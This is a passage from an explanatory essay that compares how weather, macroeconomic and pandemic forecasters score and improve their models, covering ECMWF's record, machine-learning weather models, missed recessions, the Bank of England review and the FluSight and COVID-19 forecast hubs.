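Bauer and colleagues examined ECMWF's scores from 1981 to 2013 for forecasts three, five, seven and ten days ahead. Forecasts reached a given accuracy about one day further ahead each decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a typical three-day forecast in 1980.

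It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from competition. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, once much worse than those for the northern, caught up after 1999, when better data assimilation let centres make full use of satellite data. Computing power also grew about tenfold every five years. Bauer and colleagues did not try to divide the credit between models, assimilation and observations, because each improves the others. Competition probably helped centres find and adopt improvements, but they also needed satellites and supercomputers.

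Better models do not always produce better scores. Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues (2013) reported in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* that the centre's anomaly correlation score for the northern hemisphere had been flat for over three years, even though each new model version had beaten its predecessor in tests. Weather is harder to predict in some years than in others, so ECMWF also compares its forecasts with those of an older, unchanged version of its model for the same days. If both get worse, the weather is the likely cause.

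The most recent results are similarly mixed. Haiden and colleagues found no clear recent improvement in the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's single forecast, but the average error of its six-day forecasts had reached a record low by July 2025. The share of five-day temperature forecasts with large errors had fallen from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that the November 2024 upgrade improved upper-air ensemble scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011. Forecasts are still improving, but these figures don't establish whether the pace is still a full day per decade.

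### Rivals that share their data

Countries share observations partly out of self-interest. In February 2014, ECMWF's six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong, and researchers traced much of the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept the simulated weather in that region close to what actually happened, the error over Europe halved. No European country could have fixed this with instruments on its own territory.

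Members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, have agreed to exchange core observations free of charge. In October 2025 ECMWF also made its entire catalogue of real-time forecast data free to everyone.

The WMO also sets common rules for scoring forecasts, and its designated forecasting centres regularly exchange the resulting scores. The details of the rules can affect the ranking, because each centre usually scores its forecasts against its own analysis (its estimate of the actual state of the atmosphere), and in the tropics a centre can reduce its error by producing smoother maps. The centres therefore also score their forecasts against balloon measurements, where smoothing helps less. In 2025 ECMWF led overall in the upper air, but Germany's weather service had slightly lower errors for some quantities one day ahead, and other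 centres did better on some surface forecasts.

A rival's success has led at least one centre to change its model. In October 2012 the European model predicted about a week ahead that Hurricane Sandy would turn left into the US coast. The American model, the Global Forecast System, predicted that the storm would head out to sea and did not predict the turn until several days later, according to WORLD's *NOAA gets a new weather forecasting model*. Brian Gross, the head of modelling at the US National Weather Service, credited Sandy with prompting "a concerted effort" to improve American models, as reported in Fox 5 NY's *What NOAA's major weather model upgrade means for Fox 5 forecasts*.

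In 2019 the National Weather Service replaced the model's core, the part that calculates wind and pressure. This was the first major upgrade to the core in almost 40 years, according to its *FV3 Fact Sheet*. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that forecasters had run the new model beside the old one for a year, then tested it on three more years of past weather. The new model did better than the old one on a wide range of weather.

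The upgrade did not put the United States in front. Mass (2019), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, told Congress in November 2019 that the American model was still third or fourth in skill. Many forecasters had also assumed that the European model did better on Sandy because it started from a more accurate analysis, but Satterfield (2015), in *The Real Reason U.S. Weather Models Missed The Forecast on Hurricane Sandy*, reported research that ruled this out. Comparing scores can therefore show a centre that it is behind a rival without showing it what to fix.

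Shared data makes it easier to find out why one model forecasts better than another. Researchers at GFDL (2019), an American government laboratory, used ECMWF's starting conditions to run a model with the new core. It forecast hurricanes better than ECMWF's own model did, which suggests that the core was good and that better starting conditions would help it.

Sharing also makes the models less independent. In 1997, ECMWF introduced the assimilation method described above. The French service followed in 2000, the British in 2004, the Japanese and Canadian in 2005 and the US Navy's researchers in 2009. Langland and Maue (2012) found that the five-day scores of three forecasting systems, including the European and American ones, rose and fell in similar ways from 2007 to 2012. All three systems did worse when the weather was hard to predict.

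The remaining differences between models are useful because their errors can offset each other. In 2024 the tropical Pacific cooled as an El Niño ended, and a combination of several centres' seasonal models predicted the rate of cooling somewhat better than ECMWF's model alone. Haiden and colleagues explain that some of the other models tended to be too cold, which balanced ECMWF's tendency to be too warm.

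### Checking the probabilities

Small errors in the starting state grow as a forecast runs, so forecasters can't tell from a single forecast how far to trust it. To deal with this, ECMWF has issued ensemble forecasts since 24 November 1992. Each ensemble now consists of 51 forecasts. One starts from the best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. For the other 50, ECMWF slightly alters the starting state and the model's approximations, by amounts meant to match the uncertainty in each.

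The average of the members is also a better forecast than any one of them. For the 500-hectopascal height, it is about as accurate on day nine as an individual member is on day seven. The members disagree about small details, which mostly cancel out in the average.

ECMWF checks the ensemble's calibration on specific events. For example, it publishes probabilities that a tropical cyclone will pass within 120 km of a given place during the next ten days, and later compares them with how often cyclones came that close.

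Forecasters also compare the ensemble's spread, which is the typical distance between its members and their average, with the typical error of that average. Over many forecasts, the two should be equal. If the spread is too small, the ensemble is overconfident. But a forecaster could pass this test by using the same spread every day, so ECMWF also sorts its forecasts by spread and checks that the errors are larger when the spread is larger.

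In the winter of 2024–25, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble matched its error well for the 500-hectopascal height. For temperature about 1.5 km up, the spread was too small, by more than in previous years. The November 2024 upgrade increased the spread of surface winds too much, which led some members to produce rather extreme scenarios. ECMWF noticed this within months and planned to reduce the spread.

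### Newcomers with neural networks

Until late 2022, a new competitor in global forecasting needed a supercomputer and a model with, in some cases, millions of lines of code. Then the Chinese technology company Huawei and the AI company Google DeepMind presented Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, neural networks that learn from past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over the next few hours. They forecast about ten days ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next, without solving the equations of physics.

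Both companies trained their networks on ERA5, a free ECMWF archive. ECMWF made it by running one version of its assimilation system over decades of observations, which gives a consistent record of the weather everywhere, including places with no instruments. WeatherBench, a public benchmark from 2020, had already set out standard data and scores for machine-learning forecasts. Newcomers could therefore test a model on years of past weather without first building up their own forecasting record.

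ECMWF started running machine-learning models itself in 2023, then built one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It put a single-forecast version into operation in February 2025 and a 51-member ensemble in July. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS beats the physics-based model on most measures, with errors typically 5–15% lower for forecasts several days ahead. For large-scale patterns in the upper air, the best machine-learning models can forecast about a third of a day further ahead with the same accuracy, a gain that would take roughly three years at the historical rate of progress.

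ECMWF still uses its physics-based model. AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is also coarser, at 31 km compared with 9 km, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere, oceans and land. Physics-based models also tend to catch up with machine-learning models unless developers retrain the networks on newer data. By 2025, ECMWF's physics-based model was slightly ahead of Pangu-Weather in the upper air. A second version of AIFS, which added forecasts of waves and snow cover, went live in May 2026.

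Machine learning has made weather models more varied in structure but not in the data they use. The neural networks learn from an archive that a physics-based model helped to create, and those that ECMWF runs start their forecasts from its physics-based analysis. An error in the archive or the analysis could affect every network that uses it.

A model can also do well on past weather because its developers, knowingly or not, tuned it to the test. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest avoids this by asking teams to forecast weather several weeks ahead before anyone knows the outcome. According to ECMWF (2026), the contest attracted 42 teams in its first competitive year and publishes their scores every week. A team led by Microsoft won the round for December 2025 to February 2026.

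### The conditions behind the competition

Weather forecasters benefit from known physics, daily outcomes, an agreed target, public data and state funding. The physics gave them a good model to start from, and they still use physics to turn scattered measurements into an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Because they agree on what to predict and how to score it, a forecasting centre cannot easily explain away a bad result. Public data lets outsiders enter the field, but governments pay for most of the satellites, archives and supercomputers behind it. Funding also affects who leads, and Climate Central attributed the American model's lag partly to years of decisions made under strained budgets.

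ECMWF's modellers need much longer to find out whether a change has helped their seasonal forecasts than their ordinary ones, because outcomes come less often. The centre has the same physics, staff and funding for both, but it can score more than 700 ordinary forecasts a year and has only one winter a year to check its seasonal ones. It therefore has to rely heavily on hindcasts, in which it runs the model on past conditions, and the standard set covers just 24 years. The seasonal forecast for the winter of 2024–25 correctly predicted unusual warmth in Siberia, but it missed the pattern over North America and a very warm season in Australia. More frequent feedback would not fix everything, because weather months ahead is also inherently harder to predict.

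## Why do competing macroeconomic models still miss recessions?

Many macroeconomic forecasters compete with one another, and they can check their forecasts against official statistics every quarter. Their forecasts for ordinary years are reasonably good. But they rarely predict a recession before it starts, and when one forecaster is wrong, most of the others usually are too.

### Who makes the forecasts

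Central banks forecast growth and inflation to set interest rates. Finance ministries, or watchdogs such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, do it to plan taxes and spending. Many of these institutions have their own models. The US Federal Reserve has FRB/US, the Bank of England has COMPASS, and the International Monetary Fund has G3MOD, which covers several countries. Commercial banks, consultancies and universities also publish or sell forecasts.

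Surveys give a rough idea of how many forecasters there are. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) collected forecasts for the US economy from 32 people or teams. Recent participants include Morgan Stanley, Visa, the University of Michigan and the Plastics Industry Association. In November 2025, 42 forecasters answered a survey by the National Association for Business Economics, according to CP24's *Economists see slightly faster US growth, sticky inflation in 2026* (2025). The oldest such panel, the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey*, dates from 1946. These surveys count forecasters, not models, and their numbers can't be added together because some forecasters sit on more than one panel.

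### How the models work

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, described the main types of macroeconomic model in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), his outside review of the Bank's forecasting.

*Semi-structural models*, such as FRB/US, are large systems of equations, usually with separate groups for households, firms, banks and so on. One equation might relate household spending to income and house prices, and another wages to unemployment. Economists estimate the equations from past data and then solve them together.

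*Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models* start from imaginary households and firms that plan ahead. Households decide how much to work and save, firms decide how much to invest, and the model computes prices and quantities that make all these decisions consistent. COMPASS, the Bank of England's medium-sized DSGE model, had 18 observed variables when Bernanke reviewed it. In the model, people always expected inflation to return to the Bank's 2% target in the long run, which tended to bring simulated inflation back to 2%.

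*Statistical models* use little or no economic theory. A simple one might predict next quarter's growth from the latest figures for growth and unemployment:

growthₜ₊₁ = a + b × growthₜ + c × unemploymentₜ

The forecaster chooses a, b and c to fit past data. Adding a similar equation to predict unemployment gives a small *vector autoregression*, which the forecaster can run forward one quarter at a time.

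Forecasters combine these types of model. A 2025 overview from the European Central Bank (ECB) calls them complementary and notes that central banks in the EU commonly use semi-structural models for their baseline forecasts, because these leave room for expert judgement. In July 2026 the ECB said that its large core models usually leave out supply-chain problems, so its staff use smaller models for those. According to Bernanke, no central bank relies entirely on models, and judgement sometimes matters more. Two institutions with very different models can therefore publish similar forecasts if their staff base their judgement on the same news.

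### Running many models under one rule

A survey shows which forecast came closest, but explaining why two models disagree requires running them on the same inputs. American modellers held seminars to do this in the 1970s. Today the largest collection of models for such comparisons is the Macroeconomic Model Data Base, which Volker Wieland and his team maintain in Frankfurt.

Suppose two models give different estimates of what a tax cut would do to growth. They may describe households differently, or their builders may have assumed that the central bank would react differently. The database removes the second possibility by letting users put the same interest-rate rule into every model. A well-known example is the rule that the American economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

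interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

All the terms are percentages, and the output gap is how far production is above its sustainable level. If inflation is 4% and the gap is zero, the rule sets the interest rate at 2 + 4 + 1 = 7%. Once every model contains this rule, any differences in their predictions about the tax cut must come from how they represent the rest of the economy.

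The Macroeconomic Model Data Base reached 169 models with *MMB release 3.4.1* in December 2025. In 2014 it had just over 60, including models from the Federal Reserve, the ECB, the IMF and the central banks of Sweden, Canada and Chile, according to *The Macroeconomic Model Data Base wins new users* (2014) from IMFS, the institute that hosts it. However, the total of 169 overstates the number of independent models. The eight newest came from only six papers, because two papers each supplied two versions of a model that differ only in which measure of inflation the central bank targets.

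Through the database, researchers also routinely reproduce other people's work, which AGI forecasters rarely do. Wieland's team publishes replication files for every model, and doctoral students have helped to rebuild models in a common format. The Sloan Foundation, an American charity, supported this work for three years, until December 2019. Still, researchers need real outcomes to tell which model is right, because comparing models under one rule only shows where they disagree.

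### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the models of the time could not predict the effects of a new policy, even if they forecast the next few quarters well. Modellers estimated how people had behaved under past policies. But people act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships in the model.

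One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for investment. Suppose a firm buys a machine for $100, uses it for a year and can then sell it for $85. At 14% interest, the year's use costs $114 − $85 = $29. A tax credit then covers 10% of the price of new machines. If the credit is permanent, the firm pays only $90, but the used machine also loses 10% of its value, because its buyers could get a new one for less. The year's use costs $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If everyone knows the credit will end within the year, the used machine is still worth $85. The year's use then costs $17.60, a saving of $11.40, and the firm has a much stronger reason to buy now.

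A model that treats every tax change as permanent would greatly underestimate how much investment rises during a temporary tax credit. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. Using the same interest and depreciation rates as the standard estimate, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large.

Lucas's argument also explains how several models can agree and still be wrong. Economists had used most of the major models to test whether permanently higher inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged, and all of them rejected the idea. Lucas traced their wage and price equations to a 1955 model, whose basic approach had survived in all the later ones. In his account, sellers produce more when they mistake general inflation for a higher price for their own goods. If inflation stays high, they come to expect it and the extra production stops.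 None of the models allowed for this, so comparing their results could not reveal the error.

Lucas thought the problem mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts, and he praised the forecasters' record, so his critique is a poor explanation for missed recessions. It did help change the field, since DSGE models, which try to represent people's decisions directly, grew out of his school of economics. AGI modellers face a similar difficulty when they extend METR's time-horizon trend, because most of the data come from years when people did nearly all AI research. Some try to address this with models in which AI speeds up research.

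### How many recessions forecasters saw coming

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines the IMF's forecasts and the average of private forecasts published by Consensus Economics for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or 12% of the time.

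| Date of forecast | Recessions the private consensus foresaw (of 153) | Recessions the IMF foresaw (of 153) | False alarms by the private consensus (of 1,153) | How far the consensus overestimated growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.85 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 18 | 4.82 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 81 | 27 | 2.01 points |
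| October of the same year | 118 | 113 | 33 | 0.41 points |

The test is a little unfair to forecasters because it counts a recession as foreseen only if the central forecast was below zero. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of 3% growth and a 30% chance of a 2% fall. Her average forecast is 1.5% growth, so a recession would count as a miss even though she gave it a 30% chance. The Survey of Professional Forecasters avoids this problem by collecting probabilities. In the third quarter of 2026, the panel put the risk of a fall in output at 13.3% for that quarter and 20.8% for the same quarter a year later.

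In the spring before a recession year, forecasters predicted about 3% growth on average, very close to the average for all years. If they had seen a higher risk of recession at that point, their average forecast should have been lower. This result doesn't seem to depend much on how a recession is defined. Loungani, Stekler and Tamirisa, in *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, reported that most recessions go undetected until they are well under way.

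BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a later analysis by an economist named Brigden, which found that the IMF's spring forecasts had projected 111 slumps for the same year, fewer than a quarter of those that happened. An and colleagues found that the IMF caught about half at that stage, but Brigden's sample went back to 1988 and included much smaller economies, such as Nauru. He also found that the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

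Forecasters also predict recessions that don't happen. Bernanke noted that many economists expected a US recession in 2023, but growth stayed strong. False alarms were rare in the data from An and colleagues. But a forecaster could miss fewer recessions just by predicting one every year, so any fair score has to count both missed recessions and false alarms.

An and colleagues did not settle why forecasters miss recessions. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference to their results, so the misses don't all come from sudden financial shocks. Forecasters also missed booms. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. This suggests that their methods keep forecasts too close to normal growth in both booms and recessions. Bernanke found the same tendency in COMPASS, which predicted a faster return to normal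 than occurred.

Forecasters may also miss recessions because they revise their forecasts too slowly. If they use news fully, one revision should not help anyone predict the next. In ordinary years, when the consensus fell by one point between October and April, it tended to fall by a further 0.35 points by the next October. An and colleagues quote the economist William Nordhaus's view that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". But they found no clear sign of this pattern over the same months in recession years, so slow revision is probably not the main reason forecasters miss recessions.

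### Do forecasters herd?

A forecaster herds when she moves her published forecast towards the consensus and away from what she would otherwise predict. The usual explanation is that she is protecting her reputation. Clients will remember if she alone predicts a recession that never comes, but they are less likely to blame her for missing one that everyone else missed too. Under these incentives, fifty forecasters could privately worry about a recession and all publish forecasts of growth.

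The evidence for herding is suggestive at best. An and colleagues found that errors in the IMF's and private consensus forecasts had a correlation above 0.9, which makes the two worth only about 1.05 independent forecasts by the standard formula. But correlated errors do not prove herding, because forecasters working separately would still share the same data and miss the same shocks. An and colleagues thought that the missed booms pointed more to a lack of information than to a lack of incentives. They also cite research on the G7 countries in which forecasters disagreed more in recession years, which is hard to reconcile with everyone herding in recessions.

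Forecasters also have a good reason to stay close to the consensus. Individual forecasters rarely beat it for long, so moving towards it usually makes a forecast more accurate. But a forecaster who copies the average adds no new information to it, which leaves everyone else worse off.

### An outside review of the Bank of England

Forecasters have also missed rare events other than recessions. British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points higher than the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. The Bank's governing body asked Bernanke to review its forecasting. He and his colleagues held about 60 interviews, spent three weeks inside the Bank before an interest-rate decision, and compared its forecasting record with those of six other central banks and outside forecasters.

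Bernanke found that the forecasts of the Bank's peers had worsened by a similar amount, and concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He acknowledged that this comparison could not rule out a weakness they all shared. He was more critical of the Bank's tools. Some software was out of date, and years of makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to run alternative scenarios or learn from past errors. Staff also built each forecast by adjusting the previous one, which could hide changes in how the economy worked. He made 12 recommendations, including replacing or thoroughly revising COMPASS and regularly explaining large errors.

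Some economists who follow the Bank wanted Bernanke's review to go further. Aikman and Barwell collected their responses in *The Bernanke Review*, including one titled "The Bernanke Review was a huge missed opportunity". In a later summary, Aikman and Barwell (2026) listed questions the review had left open, such as whether the Bank's policymakers should publish their preferred path of interest rates.

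The Bank of England has since acted on several recommendations. In January 2026 it published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, along with the code behind it. The typical error in its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts had risen from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. Higher energy prices explained about half of the error at the 2022 peak, and other global factors explained most of the rest. These factors did not fully explain why inflation then stayed above the Bank's successive forecasts.

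The Bank's staff also compared its forecasts with those of outside forecasters and three models, using only the data available at the time. For inflation two and three years ahead, all of them had errors within about 10% of the Bank's, including a model that used only past inflation. Competition between different kinds of model had evidently not produced one that could predict the surge in inflation. For unemployment in the current quarter, the Bank's typical error was more than three times that of a similarly simple model, partly because the government kept changing the end date of its pandemic job-support scheme.

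Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates, said in his speech *Central reservations* (2026) that each forecast still built on the previous one. From February 2025 to February 2026, the forecasts erred in the same direction, and the committee kept revising inflation down and unemployment up. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East made energy prices highly uncertain, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. This showed the uncertainty honestly, but nobody can score a scenario without a probability. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) included a central projection again, alongside scenarios.

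### Many forecasts, few recessions

Frequent results and many rivals do seem to help with routine forecasts. For inflation in the current quarter, the three models in the Bank's comparison had typical errors at least three times as large as the Bank's, because its staff also used up-to-date data and judgement. Averaging rival forecasts also helps. In forecasts made in October for the following year, the private consensus was more accurate than the IMF in 47 of the 63 countries that An and colleagues studied, although the difference was statistically significant in only 14.

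Forecasters have much less data on recessions than on ordinary growth. Between 1992 and 2014 the United States published about 90 quarterly growth figures, but its output fell in only two calendar years, 2008 and 2009, both part of the same recession. Australia had no recession by this measure. Economists can pool countries to get a larger sample, but 40 of the 153 recessions happened in 2009 and had largely the same cause.

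This also makes it hard to tell whether forecasters are improving. By April of the recession year, the consensus had foreseen 25 of the 70 recessions before 2008 and 59 of the 83 from 2008 onwards. The higher share is weak evidence of progress, because nearly half of the later recessions happened in 2009, when the financial crisis was already widely known by April. More forecasters would not have made the test more informative, because they would all have been forecasting the same few recessions.

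## How do pandemic modellers test themselves between pandemics?

Severe pandemics are too rare for anyone to build a record of forecasting them. A modeller might see two or three in a career, each with a different virus and different data. By comparison, the economists who studied missed recessions had 153 cases.

Epidemics are also hard to learn from once they are over. In September 2014, modellers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January if nobody brought the epidemic under control. The whole West African epidemic caused a little over 28,000. Governments had stepped up their response, partly because of such projections, so the lower count does not prove the projection wrong. Viboud, Sun and colleagues (2018) add in *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* that researchers struggled to compare the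 Ebola models afterwards because modellers had used different data, dates and regions. Researchers also rarely go back to check forecasts made during an outbreak, according to *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*.

Epidemiologists have therefore practised on substitutes, including seasonal flu and simulated epidemics.

### Practice on seasonal flu

The CDC has run an open flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little flu to forecast, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. At first, teams forecast how many doctor's visits would be for flu-like illness. Since 2021–22 they have forecast weekly hospital admissions of patients with laboratory-confirmed flu, nationally and in each state, up to four weeks ahead. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos,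 Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 teams in 2022–23 and 30 in 2024–25.

Each team submits ranges with probabilities attached. It might say, for example, that there is a 95% chance of between 700 and 1,400 admissions next week. The score for one range is

interval score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed it

where α is the chance the team gave of missing. For a 95% range, α is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 times the distance. If hospitals admit 1,000 patients, the team scores 700, the width of its range. If they admit 1,500, it scores 700 + 40 × 100 = 4,700. A more cautious team with a range of 500 to 1,700 would score 1,200 either way. Lower is better, so narrow ranges pay off only if they are usually right. The *weighted interval score* combines the results for several ranges with the error of the team's central estimate.

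The CDC then compares each model with a baseline, which predicts that admissions will stay at their latest level and bases the range around that prediction on past weekly changes. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 5 of 21 teams' models beat this baseline in the first season and 11 of 16 in the second.

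The CDC's ensemble of the teams' forecasts ranked second in the first season and fifth in the next. But it did badly when flu spread quickly. In one week of November 2022, as hospital admissions climbed towards an early peak, only 29% of outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges of its one-week-ahead forecasts. For its four-week-ahead forecasts, the figure was 15% in the worst week.

The ensemble has since done better against the baseline. Frutos and colleagues found that its error on national admissions was 30% below the baseline's in 2022–23 and 44% below in 2024–25, although the seasons differed in difficulty. They also tested whether giving more weight to recently accurate models would help. In every season at least one weighting method beat the simple ensemble, but it was not always the same one, so they suggested that the CDC might do best to keep weighting all models equally.

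Individual teams can improve with practice. Influpaint, a University of North Carolina model, ranked 24th of 27 on average score in 2023–24 and first of 36 a year later, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). Ranked by score relative to the baseline, it rose from 20th to 11th. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons. It also found that teams with more years of participation tended to forecast more accurately, though the link was statistically significant in only four seasons. Practice may not explain the whole link, because teams that forecast badly may be more likely to drop out.

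### Invented epidemics

Flu forecasters never have to deal with an unfamiliar disease that public health teams are trying to stamp out. In 2015, as the Ebola epidemic ended, modellers organised a challenge that came closer to that situation. It was part of RAPIDD, a programme led by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

The organisers used a published model that simulates Liberia household by household to generate four Ebola epidemics. They knew the true course of each one, but gave the forecasters data with missing records and reporting errors. Sixteen academic and government groups formed eight teams, each with its own model. Between September and December 2015 the teams forecast up to 140 quantities, including weekly cases one to four weeks ahead, the timing of the peak and the final size of the epidemic. To prevent herding, the organisers did not let teams see each other's forecasts,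 although they did circulate graphs of the average.

| Forecast of weekly cases | Average error over the four epidemics |
|---|---|
| Simple extrapolation of recent cases | 57% |
| Typical team | 40% |
| Plain average of the eight models | 30% |
| Average weighted by accuracy so far | 27% |
| The model that generated the epidemics, fitted to the noisy data | 24% |

Viboud and colleagues computed the weighted average only after the challenge had ended. Still, it came close to the model that had produced the data, so the remaining error probably came more from poor data than from poor models. More complex models did no better, though the worst model and one of the best each had only two parameters.

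In the fourth epidemic, control measures were failing, but noise in the data made cases seem to dip, and most teams' models treated the dip as the start of a decline. The median error in the predicted peak date was eight weeks, compared with zero in the other three epidemics, and every model underestimated the final size. Yet the typical team's weekly forecasts were off by only 24%, the same as in the easiest epidemic. Checking only the short-term forecasts would not have revealed that the models were missing the most important outcome.

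A simulated epidemic can contain only what its designers thought of. The teams also knew which model had generated the data and had practised on a sample. Viboud and colleagues stress that modellers need to test the simulator against real outbreaks first. The organisers could do this with data from Liberia and Guinea, but AGI forecasters have no past arrival of AGI to test a simulator against.

### Report 9

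On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published what became known as Report 9, which used a simulation called CovidSim to estimate how different measures would affect deaths and demand for hospital care. It suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The University of Cambridge notes that the report has been cited as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed, but Chawla (2020), in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, calls it one of several modelling exercises that helped to persuade politicians.

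Imperial did not release the code for its CovidSim model straight away. When software engineers examined it, some called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess". Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the simulations using a reimplementation of the model. He wrote that he could reproduce the report's results, according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*.

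Eglen's check let him answer the charge that the published numbers might have come from faulty or unrepeatable computation. But he did not review the epidemiology, and a program can correctly compute the consequences of a wrong assumption. To test the assumptions, other groups would have had to build different models of the same question. Even then, nobody could have checked the projected half a million deaths against what happened, because Britain did not let the virus spread unchecked.

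### Pooling forecasts during the pandemic

In early April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Anyone could submit weekly forecasts of US cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By May 2022 the hub had collected 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The 28 models included the hub's ensemble and two very simple models for comparison. The baseline, which worked much like FluSight's, beat or matched nine of the others. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, and the best single model had 37% less.

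Combining dozens of models was worthwhile even for a gain of two percentage points, because nobody knew in advance which model would turn out best, and the leader kept changing. The ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in every state and territory, and the only one to rank in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts. It was also well calibrated overall. Its 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes, while three models' 95% ranges contained fewer than half.

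Accuracy fell quickly as teams looked further ahead. Across teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams regularly forecast deaths in every state 20 weeks ahead, with three to four times the error of their one-week forecasts. Most of the extra error came from underestimating how far deaths could rise.

Turning points were also difficult to predict. The models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some state-level waves, including one in North Dakota, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained less than 80% of outcomes. Cramer and colleagues warn against scoring models only at turning points because that would reward constant false alarms, as it would in recession forecasting.

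The models also shared many of their errors. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) compared a selection of the hub's models for COVID-19 cases and found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of each pair. By the earlier formula, any number of such models is worth at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, independent ones. The correlation may be different for models of deaths. Dudley and Eisenberg blame similar methods, similar data and a scoring system that rewards teams only for their own accuracy. They suggest that hubs also publish how much each model improves the ensemble.

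### Did practising on flu help with COVID-19?

The flu forecasters' experience seems to have helped a little. ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models* lists the institutions behind a large comparison of flu forecasts from before the pandemic. Four of them had models in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation. All four beat the COVID-19 baseline, compared with 13 of the other 21 models (leaving out the ensemble and the two simple models). This is weak evidence, because four is a small number and some of the other teams may have forecast epidemics before. Several outsiders also did better than most of the flu groups:

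| Model's builders | In the earlier flu comparison? | Error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts Amherst | Yes | 0.63 |
| Dean Karlen, a physicist | No | 0.64 |
| Oliver Wyman, a consultancy | No | 0.72 |
| Steve McConnell, of the software firm Construx | No | 0.74 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Yes | 0.78 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Yes | 0.85 |
| Columbia University | Yes | 0.92 |

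Experience with invented epidemics did not guarantee accurate forecasts of a real one either. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had taken part in the Ebola challenge, but its COVID-19 model had about three times the baseline's error, the worst score of all. Its 95% ranges still contained 87% of outcomes, so a small number of very inaccurate forecasts may account for much of its high error.

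The weaknesses of flu forecasting carried over to COVID-19 more clearly. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, which covers FluSight's first five seasons, reports that short-term forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons and around the peak. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths later had the same problems. Experience with flu did not fully prepare teams even for changes within flu forecasting. When FluSight switched to hospital admissions in 2021–22, teams had little past data on the new target, flu peaked unusually late, and most of their models performed worse than the baseline.

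The most useful thing carried over from the flu forecasting challenges was probably the experience of organising them. The CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst had already worked on collecting, scoring and combining flu forecasts from many teams, and they had the COVID-19 hub running within weeks of the first lockdowns. The hub's ensemble forecast was more accurate over the evaluation period than any of the models it combined. Without the previous seven years of flu challenges, a country would have had to work out the rules for collecting and scoring forecasts during the emergency.

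### Scoring scenarios

Officials planning a vaccination campaign need to see further ahead than four weeks, but over several months the result depends on new variants and on what governments and the public do. Modellers handle this with scenario projections, which estimate what would happen if particular assumptions came true, whereas a forecast estimates what will happen, allowing for all the uncertainty. The figure of half a million deaths in Report 9 was a scenario projection.

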